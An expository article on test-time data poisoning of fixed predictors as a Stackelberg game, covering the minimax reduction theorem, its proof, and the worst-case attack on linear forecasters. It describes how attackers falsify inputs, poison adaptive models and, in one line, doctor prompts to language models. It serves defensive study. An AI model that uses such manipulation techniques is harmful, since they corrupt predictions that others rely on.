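# Test-time data poisoning of fixed predictors as a Stackelberg game

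## A published predictor and an attacker who alters its inputs

Test-time data poisoning means altering the inputs to a machine-learning model after it has been trained, to change its predictions. A common example is an applicant who lies on an insurance form. The insurer uses a pricing model, built from the records of past customers, to estimate from her answers what she will cost, and sets her premium from that estimate. She cannot change the model, which stays the same from one application to the next, but she can give a false age or credit history. The insurer can check some of her answers with third parties.

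The example comes from Alfeld, Zhu and Barford's *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (2017). They asked which action the insurer should take if it knows nothing about the applicant's motives. They assumed that the insurer publishes both its model and its chosen action, and that the applicant studies both before filling in the form. Whether a defender should keep something secret is a separate dispute. Spam filters, card-fraud detectors and market forecasts face the same problem, because their data comes from outsiders with a stake in the result.

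In all these cases, the *predictor* is the trained function f, and x is the true input, here the honest answers to the form. The attacker adds a *perturbation* α, so the defender receives x + α and predicts f(x + α). The perturbations available to her make up her *feasible set*, A. The prediction she wants is her *target*, and the trouble or expense of a perturbation is her *effort*. The defender's move is a *defense action*, β. For example, if the insurer verifies the applicant's age, entering a false age has no effect, and her feasible set shrinks from A to A_β. The defender never sees x, so it cannot undo the alteration or find out how far off its prediction was.

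### What "poisoning" means

An attacker can also act before the insurer builds the model, by slipping false customer records into its files. This can distort the prices of applicants who answer every question honestly. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, distinguishes the two kinds of attack by whether they influence the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Attacks on training do, while attacks at inference, when the model is in use, work only through the input. The survey also mentions a mixed case, in which a spam filter or intrusion detector keeps training while in use and an attacker slowly alters it with crafted inputs.

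Alfeld and colleagues used "poisoning" for attacks at either stage, but most later authors keep the word for training. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes targeted poisoning as injecting malicious data into training. An attack on a finished model is now usually called "evasion". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists evasion and poisoning as separate attacks on predictive systems, according to the OECD's summary. "Evasion" fits the insurer a little awkwardly because the term developed in work on filters that sort items into good and bad, where the attacker wants a bad item to pass. An insurance applicant may want to move a number up or down by any amount.

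"Test-time poisoning" can also mean something quite different, an attack on a model that keeps adjusting its parameters while in use. This practice, called test-time adaptation, is meant to help models cope with conditions that the training data did not cover, such as traffic signs in bad weather. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked four such methods. In one of them, the system adjusts part of the network by having it guess how far each new image has been turned, then classifies the image. The adjustments carry over to the next image. The attackers could submit images but could not see the model's parameters or even its answers, so they prepared their images on a surrogate model that they trained on similar data. Ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of this system from 76.20% to 41.83%.

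*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the traditional attack on a static model spoils the prediction for the attacker's own input, while poisoning an adaptive model spoils the predictions for other users' inputs. The adaptive meaning is still current. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies a shared service that updates its parameters on each batch of inputs, so that one customer's images can change the label on another's. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) defines test-time poisoning as the use of malicious inputs to steer a model's adaptation. Usage is not settled, though, since *Thought-Transfer* (2026) applies the phrase to doctored prompts and demonstrations given to language models whose parameters stay fixed, which is much closer to the 2017 sense.

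The problem excludes adaptive models. The insurer's model is a fixed predictor, so one applicant's lie changes only her own quote. The defender's loss from an attack is therefore the distance between f(x + α) and f(x) for the altered input.

### A game with a leader and a follower

The insurer announces its checks, and the applicant then decides how to fill in the form. Economists call this kind of contest a *Stackelberg game*. One player, the *leader*, commits to a move, and the other, the *follower*, sees it and replies. The follower's *best response* is the reply that best serves her own interests, given the leader's move. A leader who understands this chooses the move whose best response harms the leader least.

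In this example with invented figures, the insurer can verify either age or credit history but not both. A false age lowers both the predicted cost and the premium by $200, and a false credit history lowers both by $300. Lying about age costs the applicant the equivalent of $20 in effort, and lying about credit history costs $350 because it requires forged papers. A lie about a verified answer changes neither the prediction nor the premium, but the applicant still bears the cost of the effort. Each cell below gives the insurer's loss (its prediction error), followed by the applicant's net gain.

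| Insurer's action | Applicant falsifies age | Applicant falsifies credit history | Applicant answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify age | 0, −20 | 300, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Verify credit history | 200, 180 | 0, −350 | 0, 0 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move and working back. If the insurer verifies age, the applicant's three replies give her −20, −50 and 0, so she tells the truth and the insurer loses nothing. If the insurer verifies credit history, her replies give her 180, −350 and 0, so she lies about her age and the insurer loses 200. The insurer anticipates these choices and therefore verifies age.

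This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimization that has another optimization as a constraint. The insurer picks β to minimize its loss L(β, α*(β)), where α*(β) solves the applicant's own problem given β. To choose β this way, the insurer has to know what the applicant wants and what she loses by lying.

A second applicant might get forged papers for $10. If the insurer verified age, she would falsify her credit history, gain $290 and leave the insurer with a loss of 300. An insurer that cannot tell which applicant it faces may consider only its own losses, find the largest in each row (300 if it verifies age, 200 if it verifies credit history) and choose the row where the largest loss is smallest. It would then verify credit history instead of age. This is a *minimax problem*, in which the insurer minimizes over β the maximum over α of L(β, α). Against the first applicant, however, this choice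 loses the insurer 200 when it could have lost nothing.

The minimax calculation treats the applicant as if she only wanted to make the insurer's error as large as possible. A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The game in the table is *non-zero-sum* because both sides lose when the insurer verifies age and the first applicant forges her credit history anyway. Alfeld and colleagues model the contest with any actual attacker as non-zero-sum, and prove that a defender who knows nothing of the attacker's target, loss or effort can replace the bilevel problem with a minimax one.

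In the table, the insurer makes a *pure* commitment to a single action. It could instead make a *mixed* commitment by announcing the probability of each action, such as a 40% chance of verifying age and a 60% chance of verifying credit history. Alfeld and colleagues used only pure commitments for brevity.

### Who moves first

The order of moves can matter as much as the payoffs. Suppose the second applicant, the one with cheap forged papers, moves first, and the insurer sees which answer is false before it decides what to verify. The insurer will verify that answer. Since any lie would cost her something without any gain, she tells the truth, and the insurer's loss drops from 200 to zero. A real insurer cannot play this way because it receives the altered form without the true answers.

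Researchers who study training-time poisoning often make the attacker the leader. She plants bad data, and the defender then trains a model on the data it has collected. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) have the attacker add points equal to 3% of the training set. She chooses them to do the most harm after the defender has fitted its model to the combined data, which is the follower's best response. They consider the opposite order realistic too, depending on how aware the defender is of poisoning, and they tested both orders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

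| Model under attack | Accuracy on clean data | Drop with attacker leading | Drop with defender leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 points | 2.56 points |
| Three-layer neural network | 98.04% | 1.50 points | 1.06 points |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |

The attack did less damage in all three cases when the defender led, though the difference was slight for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also tried a zero-sum version, in which the attacker maximizes the training loss that the defender minimizes. That attack had almost no effect, lowering logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and leaving the convolutional network slightly more accurate than before. Training loss was a poor guide to harm on new data. So the zero-sum assumption is a bad approximation for an attacker who poisons training, although it loses nothing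 for a defender with a fixed predictor and an unknown attacker.

The defender of a fixed predictor leads because its model is in place before any application arrives. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) analyze the question more generally and find that the slower player leads. A defender who never retrains is the extreme case. If a spam filter stays in place for many months, spammers have time to study it and write messages that get through, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer has to plan for the filter that will exist after she sends her messages, so she leads. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how both sides learn, play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

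A predictor's owner can sometimes do better by following than by leading. Zrnic and colleagues found that in one standard problem, logistic regression where people can change their features but not their true labels, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead. An owner who refuses to retrain cannot reach that equilibrium.

Many lenders and insurers probably fall between the extremes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on models whose release changes the data they later receive. For example, a bank trains a model of default risk, applicants adjust their payment patterns to suit it, the old correlations no longer hold, and the bank retrains, which starts the cycle again. The game with a fixed predictor covers one round of that cycle, from the model's release to the applicants' responses, which for a firm that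 reprices every quarter is one quarter.

### Kinds of evidence

Proofs, simulations, benchmarks and field observations support different sorts of claim about this game. A proof holds for every attacker who fits its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether real attackers do. A simulation can show how much a defense helps with particular data. Alfeld and colleagues used real futures prices in theirs, but computed the attacks themselves. Benchmarks run actual attack programs against actual models under common rules, so they can show that an attack works or that a defense fails, but much depends on what the rules allow the attacker to do. Su and colleagues argue that earlier tests of adaptive models overstated the danger by letting the attacker read the model's current parameters, use other people's inputs, or submit all her poison before adaptation began. Field observation is the only direct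 evidence of what people do when money is at stake. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson of ride-share drivers who occasionally logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then came back. This establishes that people will study a pricing rule and act on it together. Field observation cannot easily show what they would have done under another rule, and it misses manipulation that nobody noticed.

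## The game, and the proof that one worst-case attacker stands for all

An insurer that can verify either age or credit history, and knows what each lie would cost the applicant, can solve its game with a small table. The 2017 model by Alfeld and colleagues drops both simplifications. The true input x is a list of numbers of any length, the attacker can alter it in any way her feasible set allows, and the defender does not know what she wants. The predictor f may perform regression, classification, ranking, or clustering. In their first theorem, they prove that such a defender can prepare for a single imagined attacker, who pushes the prediction as far as she can from its value on the true input.

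### What defines an attacker

The attacker in the model has a target t, a feasible set A and an effort function g, which is never negative. She also has a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the actual prediction lies from t and equals zero only when the two coincide. Once the defender has chosen β, she picks the perturbation in A_β that makes the sum of her loss and her effort smallest:

α* = the α in A_β that minimizes ℓ(f(x + α) − t) + g(α)

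Alfeld, Zhu and Barford introduced this attacker a year earlier, in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (2016), to study forecasts. They called her attack *attractive* because it pulls the forecast toward a target. A *repulsive* attack moves the forecast as far as possible from its original value.

Their examples show how the feasible set A differs from the effort function g. In one, a hacker who controls a network of hijacked computers wants to distort a forecast of a website's traffic. She can add false visits each day, up to the number her machines can produce, but she cannot remove real ones. In another, a trader who holds a stock of some commodity can inflate past figures by at most that stock in total. Both are hard limits, so they belong in A. A paper mill that wants to distort an electricity forecast can switch on heaters or cut production, but it then pays for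 the power or loses the output, and g accounts for those costs.

### The order of play and who knows what

The game has four steps:

1. The defender chooses an action β from its set of possible actions, B.
2. The attacker observes f, β and the true input x.
3. She chooses a perturbation α from A_β.
4. The defender receives x + α, predicts f(x + α), and suffers a loss D(f(x + α) − f(x)), where D is its own measure of distance between predictions.

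| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor f and action β | Knows | Knows |
| Feasible set A_β | Knows | Knows |
| True input x | Never learns | Sees before moving |
| Target, attacker loss and effort | Does not know | Knows |
| Shift in the prediction | Cannot observe | Can compute |

Because the defender never sees x, it cannot observe its loss or learn from experience. It could keep inspecting the wrong input without finding out, so it has to work out the best action beforehand.

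An attacker could plausibly know f when the model is small. Alfeld and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an attacker who watches enough forecasts from a linear model can work out its coefficients exactly. The assumption that she sees the whole input before she acts is less realistic, since someone falsifying daily figures may have to report Wednesday's before she knows Thursday's. The paper left that weaker attacker for later work, but noted that she can never do better than one who sees everything first. A defense that holds against the informed attacker therefore also holds against the weaker one.

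The defender knows the attacker's limits but not her aims. Alfeld and colleagues wanted a defender to be able to use the model to work out how much it would gain by limiting an attacker further, through legal or technical means, and that calculation starts from her current limits. Limits are also easier to estimate from outside than aims. For example, others can often guess the size of a trader's gas store, but she may be the only one who knows her plans for it.

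### A forecast from two prices

The running example in the 2017 paper is a forecaster who uses a stock's prices on Wednesday (W) and Thursday (T) to predict Friday's and Saturday's. The rule multiplies the latest price by 1.5 and subtracts the one before:

Friday = 1.5T − W

Saturday = 1.5 × Friday − T = 1.25T − 1.5W

The numbers can be negative, so they are easiest to read as deviations from an average price. If W = 2 and T = 4, the forecast is 4 for Friday and 2 for Saturday. Anyone who knows these four numbers and the form of the rule can recover its coefficients by solving two equations, 4 = 4a + 2b and 2 = 4a + 4b, which give a = 1.5 and b = −1.

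The attacker adds α_W to Wednesday's price and α_T to Thursday's. The forecasts then shift by 1.5α_T − α_W and 1.25α_T − 1.5α_W, whatever the true prices were. Her limit is α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1, so she can change one price by a full unit or both by less. The defender's loss is the sum of the two squared shifts. The defender can inspect one of the two days, and the attacker cannot falsify that day's price.

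If the defender inspects Wednesday, then α_W = 0, α_T can be anything from −1 to 1, and the loss is (1.5α_T)² + (1.25α_T)² = 3.8125α_T². The defender's actual loss depends on the attacker. The table gives four possible attackers when the honest forecast is (4, 2), all with zero effort and with squared distance from the target as their loss.

| Attacker's target (Friday, Saturday) | Her best response | Her loss | Defender's loss |
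|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 3.25) | Raise Thursday by 1 | 0 | 3.81 |
| (4.75, 2.625) | Raise Thursday by 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| (4, 2) | Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| (5.25, 0.5) | Change nothing | 3.81 | 0 |

The last attacker wants a higher forecast for Friday and a lower one for Saturday. Both forecasts rise and fall with Thursday's price, so changing it brings her no closer to her goal, and she leaves it alone.

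### The defender's problem

The defender does not know which attacker it faces, so it prepares for the worst of them. Written out, it chooses β to minimize

the largest value of D(f(x + α*) − f(x)) over all x, t, ℓ and g,

where α* minimizes ℓ(f(x + α) − t) + g(α) over A_β.

This is a bilevel problem with an extra layer in the middle. The outer layer is the defender's choice, the middle layer is a search over every input and every kind of attacker, and the inner layer is that attacker's optimization. *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2022) describes this timing in general terms. The leader commits first, the facts it did not know are then settled, and a "wait-and-see" follower replies knowing both. Because the leader cannot predict the reply, it hedges against the worst one.

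In Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, two firms sell the same good, and the larger one sets its output first. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through the case where price falls linearly as output rises. The leader earns an eighth more than it would if both firms chose at the same time, and the follower earns seven-sixteenths less. This gain depends on the leader knowing the follower's costs and the demand well enough to calculate the follower's output in advance. The defender of a published predictor also commits first, but has a harder task because it lacks the equivalent knowledge of the attacker.

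Solving the three-layer problem head-on looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many loss and effort functions to search through. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper removes them. It states that the bilevel problem is equivalent to this one, in which the defender chooses β to minimize

the largest value of D(f(x + α) − f(x)) over all x and all α in A_β.

The target, the attacker's loss and the effort no longer appear. Alfeld, Barford and Zhu's *Optimal Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, a shorter preliminary version of the work, states the equivalence but omits the proof.

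### The proof

Fix an action β and a true input x. Let e₁ be the largest loss that any attacker can cause by playing her best response, whatever her target, loss and effort. Let e₂ be the largest loss that any perturbation in A_β can cause, whether or not any attacker would choose it. The two problems are identical except that one has e₁ where the other has e₂, so it is enough to show that e₁ = e₂ for every β and x.

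**e₁ is at most e₂.** Every attacker's best response is a perturbation in A_β. We compute e₁ by maximizing over only these best responses, and e₂ by maximizing over all of A_β. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum.

**e₁ is at least e₂.** Let α_rep be the perturbation in A_β that does the defender the most harm, which is the optimal repulsive attack. Now invent an attacker for whom this is the right move. Her effort is zero for every perturbation. She measures distance with the defender's own loss function, D. Her target is f(x + α_rep), the worst prediction she can reach. She therefore minimizes

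D(f(x + α) − f(x + α_rep)).

This quantity is never negative and equals zero at α = α_rep, so α_rep is a best response for her. She causes a loss of e₂. The search for e₁ includes her, so e₁ cannot be smaller than e₂. The two are equal, which proves the theorem.

This recipe produces the first attacker in the price table. When Wednesday is inspected, the most harmful perturbation raises Thursday's price by 1, which gives the forecast (5.5, 3.25). An attacker who wants exactly that forecast, and faces no penalty for changing the data, will make the same change, though she isn't trying to hurt the forecaster.

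The proof gives the invented attacker the defender's loss function for convenience. She can hit her target exactly, so any loss function that is zero only at the target would lead her to the same prediction. The proof also assumes that a most harmful perturbation exists. If the feasible set excludes its boundary, there may only be perturbations whose damage approaches a limit without reaching it. Applying the same construction to each of them yields attackers whose damage approaches that limit, so the two values still agree.

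### Why ties do no harm

The proof shows that α_rep is *a* best response for the invented attacker, but she may have others. Such ties cause trouble in bilevel problems. Salas gives a small example in which the leader picks a number x to minimize |x| + y, while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. The follower picks 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x = 0. If she picks y = 0 when indifferent, the leader's best choice is x = 0, for a total of 0. If she picks y = 1, the total at x = 0 is 1, and the leader does better with a slightly negative x. Moving that x closer to 0 always lowers the total further, so the leader has no best choice.

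Authors therefore have to say how the follower breaks ties. Under the *optimistic* convention she chooses the tied option that is best for the leader, and under the *pessimistic* convention the one that is worst for it. The usual "strong" *Stackelberg equilibrium* is optimistic. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) adopts the pessimistic convention, arguing that although a single indifferent follower might favor the leader, several followers may have no reason to settle on the leader's preferred equilibrium. An attacker is even less likely to favor the leader. Alfeld and colleagues adopt the pessimistic convention without naming it, since their bilevel problem includes the attacker's chosen perturbation among the variables to maximize over.

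Their theorem holds under either convention. The invented attacker is indifferent only between perturbations that give her zero loss, and those all produce the same prediction, f(x + α_rep). The defender's loss depends only on the prediction, so that loss is e₂ whichever perturbation she picks. Several perturbations may also be equally harmful. For example, lowering Thursday's price by 1 does as much damage as raising it by 1. Either can then serve as α_rep, and the corresponding target determines which one the attacker uses. Salas's other difficulty, a leader with no best choice, does not arise when the defender has a finite list of actions, because some action always has the smallest worst case.

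### How a non-zero-sum game becomes zero-sum

The four attackers in the price table are not playing a zero-sum game, because there is no fixed relation between their losses and the defender's. The third attacker wants the honest forecast, so neither she nor the defender loses anything. The first attacker loses nothing while the defender loses 3.81, and the fourth has a loss while the defender has none.

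A defender facing an unknown attacker ignores the attacker's gains and considers only how much it could lose. By Theorem 1, the most it could lose with each action is the largest loss over A_β. It would lose the same amount to an opponent whose gain was defined as the defender's loss. The zero-sum game is thus a way to calculate the defender's worst case without assuming that anyone is malicious. Alfeld and colleagues call the imagined opponent a phantom.

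The worst-case attacker's target, f(x + α_rep), changes with the day the defender inspects, because α_rep depends on that day. When the defender switches from Wednesday to Thursday, a different forecast becomes the worst one within the attacker's reach, and that forecast becomes her target. One real attacker may not be the worst for every action, so each row of the defender's comparison uses the attacker who is worst for that row's action.

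*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) reaches a very similar reduction from the opposite starting point. The leader knows the follower's payoffs but doesn't trust her to choose well. She may pick any reply whose payoff is within δ of her best, and the leader assumes she picks the one that hurts it most. The leader's guaranteed payoff never rises as δ grows. Once δ is larger than any difference between the follower's payoffs, she might pick any reply, and the leader is left with its *maximin* value, the best payoff it can guarantee against every possible reply. (Minimax is the same idea stated in losses.) The follower might pick any reply here because she might blunder badly enough, whereas in the 2017 model the attacker always makes her best move, and any perturbation could be that move under some set of aims.

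### When the defender knows more

Unlike the second half of the proof, the first half uses only the fact that the perturbation lies in A_β. It therefore holds whatever else we learn about the attacker's aims, and the minimax value remains an upper bound on the loss. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, a 2017 paper on games with many moves, likewise points out that a leader who prepares for the worst follower in a given set will be no worse off against any other follower in that set.

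The second half of the proof holds only if the invented attacker, or one equally harmful, could exist. Suppose the forecaster has inspected Wednesday and knows that the attacker has zero effort, measures her loss by squared distance, and wants to move the forecast at most half as far as she could. The second attacker in the price table is then the worst he can face. His worst case is 0.95, and the minimax figure of 3.81 overstates it by a factor of about four.

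Suppose the defender knows that the attacker bears an effort of 3.8125α_T² for changing Thursday's price. Knowing an effort of this kind does not lower the worst case if the target can be anywhere. An attacker who wants the forecast (5.5, 3.25) now raises the price by 0.5 instead of the full unit, and the defender loses 0.95 instead of 3.81. But another attacker with the same effort might want (7, 4.5), which is twice as far from the honest forecast. Her best response is to raise the price by the full unit, so the defender loses 3.81 again. An attacker who cares more about her target has the same effect.

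Fixing the target and the attacker loss does not lower the worst case if the model requires only that effort is non-negative. The model then allows an attacker for whom α_rep takes no effort and every other perturbation, including no change at all, takes a prohibitive amount. She will choose α_rep whatever her target is. Few real people find telling the truth harder than telling one particular lie. A defender could reasonably assume that telling the truth takes no effort, which implies that nobody lies in order to end up further from their target. With a known target, that assumption can bring the true worst case below the minimax value.

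A loose bound matters mainly because it may lead the defender to choose the wrong action, as the insurer's $200 loss to the first applicant showed. Gan and colleagues constructed a game, with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which the maximin strategy guarantees the leader at least 0.25 less than the best strategy would, even though the follower is only slightly unreliable. The minimax action is right for a defender that knows only the attacker's limits, but even partial knowledge of the attacker's aims is a reason to recalculate.

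Penalties also have no effect on the minimax problem. If an exchange doubles its fine for false price reports, g increases, but the computed worst case does not change because g does not appear in the calculation. An inspection lowers the worst case by removing perturbations from the feasible set. A legal measure lowers it only if it does the same, for example by taking away the attacker's access to the data feed. Ignoring penalties is overcautious for most attackers, who presumably want to avoid fines.

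### When the limits are wrong

Errors about the feasible set are more serious, because they undermine the first half of the proof. If the attacker can use a perturbation outside A_β, the theorem does not bound the loss. Suppose the forecaster inspects Wednesday and believes the attacker can move Thursday's price by 1, when she can move it by 2. The shift in the forecast doubles, and the squared loss rises from 3.81 to 15.25. He will not notice, because he never observes his loss. Overestimating what she can do is safer, because a larger feasible set can only raise the computed maximum. The bound still holds, although it may lead him to choose the wrong inspection.

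The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the choice of distance measure and radius is a modeling assumption, and that different choices reflect very different ideas of a "small" change. In the price example, the limit α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1 describes a circle. If the attacker can instead move each price by up to 1 independently, the feasible set is a square that contains the circle. Both limits let her change a single price by up to 1. With neither day inspected, the worst loss over the circle is about 6.9, but in the square she can raise Wednesday by 1 and lower Thursday by 1 together, for a loss of 13.8.

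A linear forecaster's worst-case loss grows smoothly with the error in the assumed limit on the attacker. If the attacker's reach is 10% larger than assumed, the worst squared loss is 21% higher. Classifiers can fail much more abruptly. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a defender that publishes a classifier once, without knowing what it costs people to change their inputs. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error about the true cost can reduce the classifier to trivial accuracy in the worst case. Its solution is also a minimax problem, taken over a set of possible costs. The accuracy result supports the decision in the 2017 model not to rely on an estimate of effort. It should also worry anyone who relies on an estimate of the feasible set, because a hard limit is a cost that becomes infinite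 at the boundary.

### The worst input and the missing measure of accuracy

The defender also assumes the worst about the true input, which for a classifier can give very different actions the same worst-case loss. Take an insurer that only accepts or declines, and counts a loss of 1 whenever a lie changes the decision. Some possible applicant sits just below the cutoff and would cross it with the smallest useful lie. Unless an action blocks every lie that affects the score, its worst-case loss is therefore 1, whether the insurer verifies one answer out of ten or nine. Theorem 1 still holds, but the minimax problem cannot rank these actions. To compare them, the insurer would have to restrict the inputs it considers or average over them.

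Alfeld and colleagues suggest that a defense action could be a choice between several models instead of an inspection. The theorem covers this case because the proof works with one action at a time. But the defender's loss is then a poor guide, because it measures how far an attack moves a model's prediction and ignores how accurate the prediction was without the attack. A model that forecasts the same price every day would have the lowest loss, since no attack can move its prediction. A defender choosing between models therefore needs to include accuracy in the loss.

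Inspections of a linear forecaster avoid both problems. The model stays the same whichever day the defender inspects, and the shift in the forecast does not depend on the true prices, so assuming the worst about them does not change the result. The remaining task is to find the largest shift still possible after each inspection.

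## Calculating the best defense for a linear predictor

To compare inspections, the forecaster must solve the repulsive attacker's problem for each one. This problem can be far harder than the one a real attacker faces. Alfeld and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing a type of predictor, a loss and a limit on the attacker for which an ordinary computer can find the worst attack quickly.

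### Why a pull is easier to compute than a push

An attacker with a target wants to bring the prediction as close to it as possible. If the predictor is linear, the squared distance between the prediction and the target is a *convex* (bowl-shaped) function of the perturbation, so a computer can minimize it by moving downhill from any starting point without getting stuck partway. The method also needs a convex feasible set, meaning one without dents or gaps, and a convex effort function. An effort function that adds a fixed amount for each falsified answer, for example, is not convex.

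Alfeld and colleagues (2016) gave a tractable method for attractive attacks on linear forecasters. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, studied an attacker who wants to make the forecasts follow a chosen path with as little effort as possible. For linear models, they computed the best attack with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering.

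A repulsive attacker instead seeks the bowl's highest point within the feasible set. This point lies on the set's edge, which may have many separate peaks. If she can alter each input by up to one unit in either direction, the feasible set is a *box* and the highest point is at one of its corners. A box has 4 corners for two inputs, 32 for five, and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. A corner may have a higher loss than all its neighbors but a lower loss than a distant corner.

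This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) gives a short proof that is easy to restate in terms of forecasts. Suppose a model predicts the price gap between various pairs of towns, and the attacker can push each town's price up or down by 1. Pushing two towns' prices in the same direction leaves their gap unchanged, while pushing them in opposite directions shifts the gap by 2 and adds 4 to the squared loss. Her most damaging attack therefore pushes one group of towns up and the rest down, choosing the groups to split as many of the forecast pairs as possible. With three towns and all three gaps, she separates one town from the other two, for a loss of 8. For a large network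 of towns, finding the best split is the *maximum cut* problem, which is NP-hard.

*A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) discusses a fast method that always finds a corner with at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the largest possible loss. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard. An upper bound is more useful to a defender, and the same method gives one that is at most 57% above the largest possible loss. This bound provides a useful safety margin, but it may not be precise enough to choose between inspections, since the two in the price example differ by only 17%.

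The hardness result concerns models with many inputs and many outputs. With five inputs, a computer can try all 32 corners. With a single output, such as an insurance premium, the problem is easy for any number of inputs, because the attacker pushes each input in the direction that raises (or lowers) the prediction. With two outputs, the shifts the attacker can cause fill a polygon with at most twice as many corners as there are inputs.

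*Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for a range of losses and limits when no entry of the model's matrix is negative. For such a matrix, the answer in the box case is to push every input up by the full amount, which raises every prediction as far as possible. Objois and Vladu note that the same approach works if changing the signs of whole rows and columns would remove all the negative entries. This is true of the price example, where both forecasts fall with Wednesday's price and rise with Thursday's.

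A defender should not count on the difficulty of the calculation for protection. As the proof of Theorem 1 showed, the worst perturbation is also the best response of some attacker with a target. An attacker who already wants that particular prediction can do the maximum damage by solving only the easy minimization.

### The linear case

Alfeld and colleagues took a predictor of the form f(x) = Mx, where M is a matrix with one row for each prediction and one column for each input. In the price example,

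Friday's row: −1, 1.5

Saturday's row: −1.5, 1.25

Suppose a forecaster predicts one day at a time, using each forecast to make the next. Each step turns the pair (Wednesday, Thursday) into (Thursday, Friday) using the matrix S, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1.5). Applying S twice gives (Friday, Saturday), so M = S².

Linearity removes the true input from the problem:

f(x + α) − f(x) = M(x + α) − Mx = Mα

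The forecaster can therefore compute the worst attack before any prices arrive. A constant term in the model, such as an insurer's base premium, cancels in the same way.

The defender's loss is the *squared Mahalanobis norm* (Mα)ᵀW(Mα), where the matrix W sets how much each error counts. If W is the identity matrix, the loss is the sum of squared errors.

The attacker's limit is αᵀCα ≤ c². The matrix C sets the shape of the feasible set, an ellipsoid, and the number c sets its size. Both W and C must be *positive definite*, so every nonzero error gives the defender a positive loss and every nonzero perturbation counts toward the attacker's limit. The defender has finitely many actions, so it can find the worst attack for each one and pick the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Alfeld and colleagues left infinite sets of actions to later work.

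### Theorem 2

Their second theorem gives the worst attack in this setting. To derive it, they turn the attacker's ellipsoid into a sphere and then find how far a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.

Any positive definite matrix has a kind of square root, so we can write W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG. Let ‖v‖ stand for the ordinary length of a vector v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The loss and the limit become

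loss = ‖VMα‖²

limit: ‖Gα‖ ≤ c

Now change variables by setting u = Gα/c, so that α = cG⁻¹u. The limit on the attacker is then ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and

loss = c²‖VMG⁻¹u‖²

Write K for the product VMG⁻¹. The matrix KᵀK has a set of perpendicular directions s₁, s₂, and so on, which it stretches without turning. It multiplies them by σ₁², σ₂², and so on, in decreasing order. The numbers σ are the *singular values* of K, and the directions are its *right singular vectors*. If u has components a₁, a₂, … along these directions, then

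‖Ku‖² = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + …

The squares of the components add up to at most 1, so the sum is largest when u lies entirely along s₁. Hence

α_rep = cG⁻¹s₁

worst loss = c²σ₁²

In their preliminary version, Alfeld and colleagues omit the square from the loss. The omission doesn't change the ranking of the actions, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order, but it makes the size of the loss wrong.

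Since c² multiplies the loss for every action, the best action does not depend on c. The forecaster can therefore choose an inspection without knowing the absolute amounts by which the attacker can move prices, as long as he knows their relative sizes across days.

For a large matrix, Alfeld and colleagues suggest the *power method*, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by KᵀK. The component along s₁ grows fastest and soon dominates. In the price example, multiplying the starting vector "raise Thursday by 1" once and rescaling the result to length 1 gives an attack with a loss of 6.915, compared with the exact maximum of 6.918.

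### The price example

With plain squared errors and the limit α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1, both V and G are the identity matrix, so K = M. Multiplying out MᵀM gives

Wednesday's row: 3.25, −3.375

Thursday's row: −3.375, 3.8125

The two entries on the diagonal are the losses from changing one price by a full unit. The negative entry beside them shows that changes in opposite directions reinforce each other. The squared singular values solve

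λ² − 7.0625λ + 1 = 0

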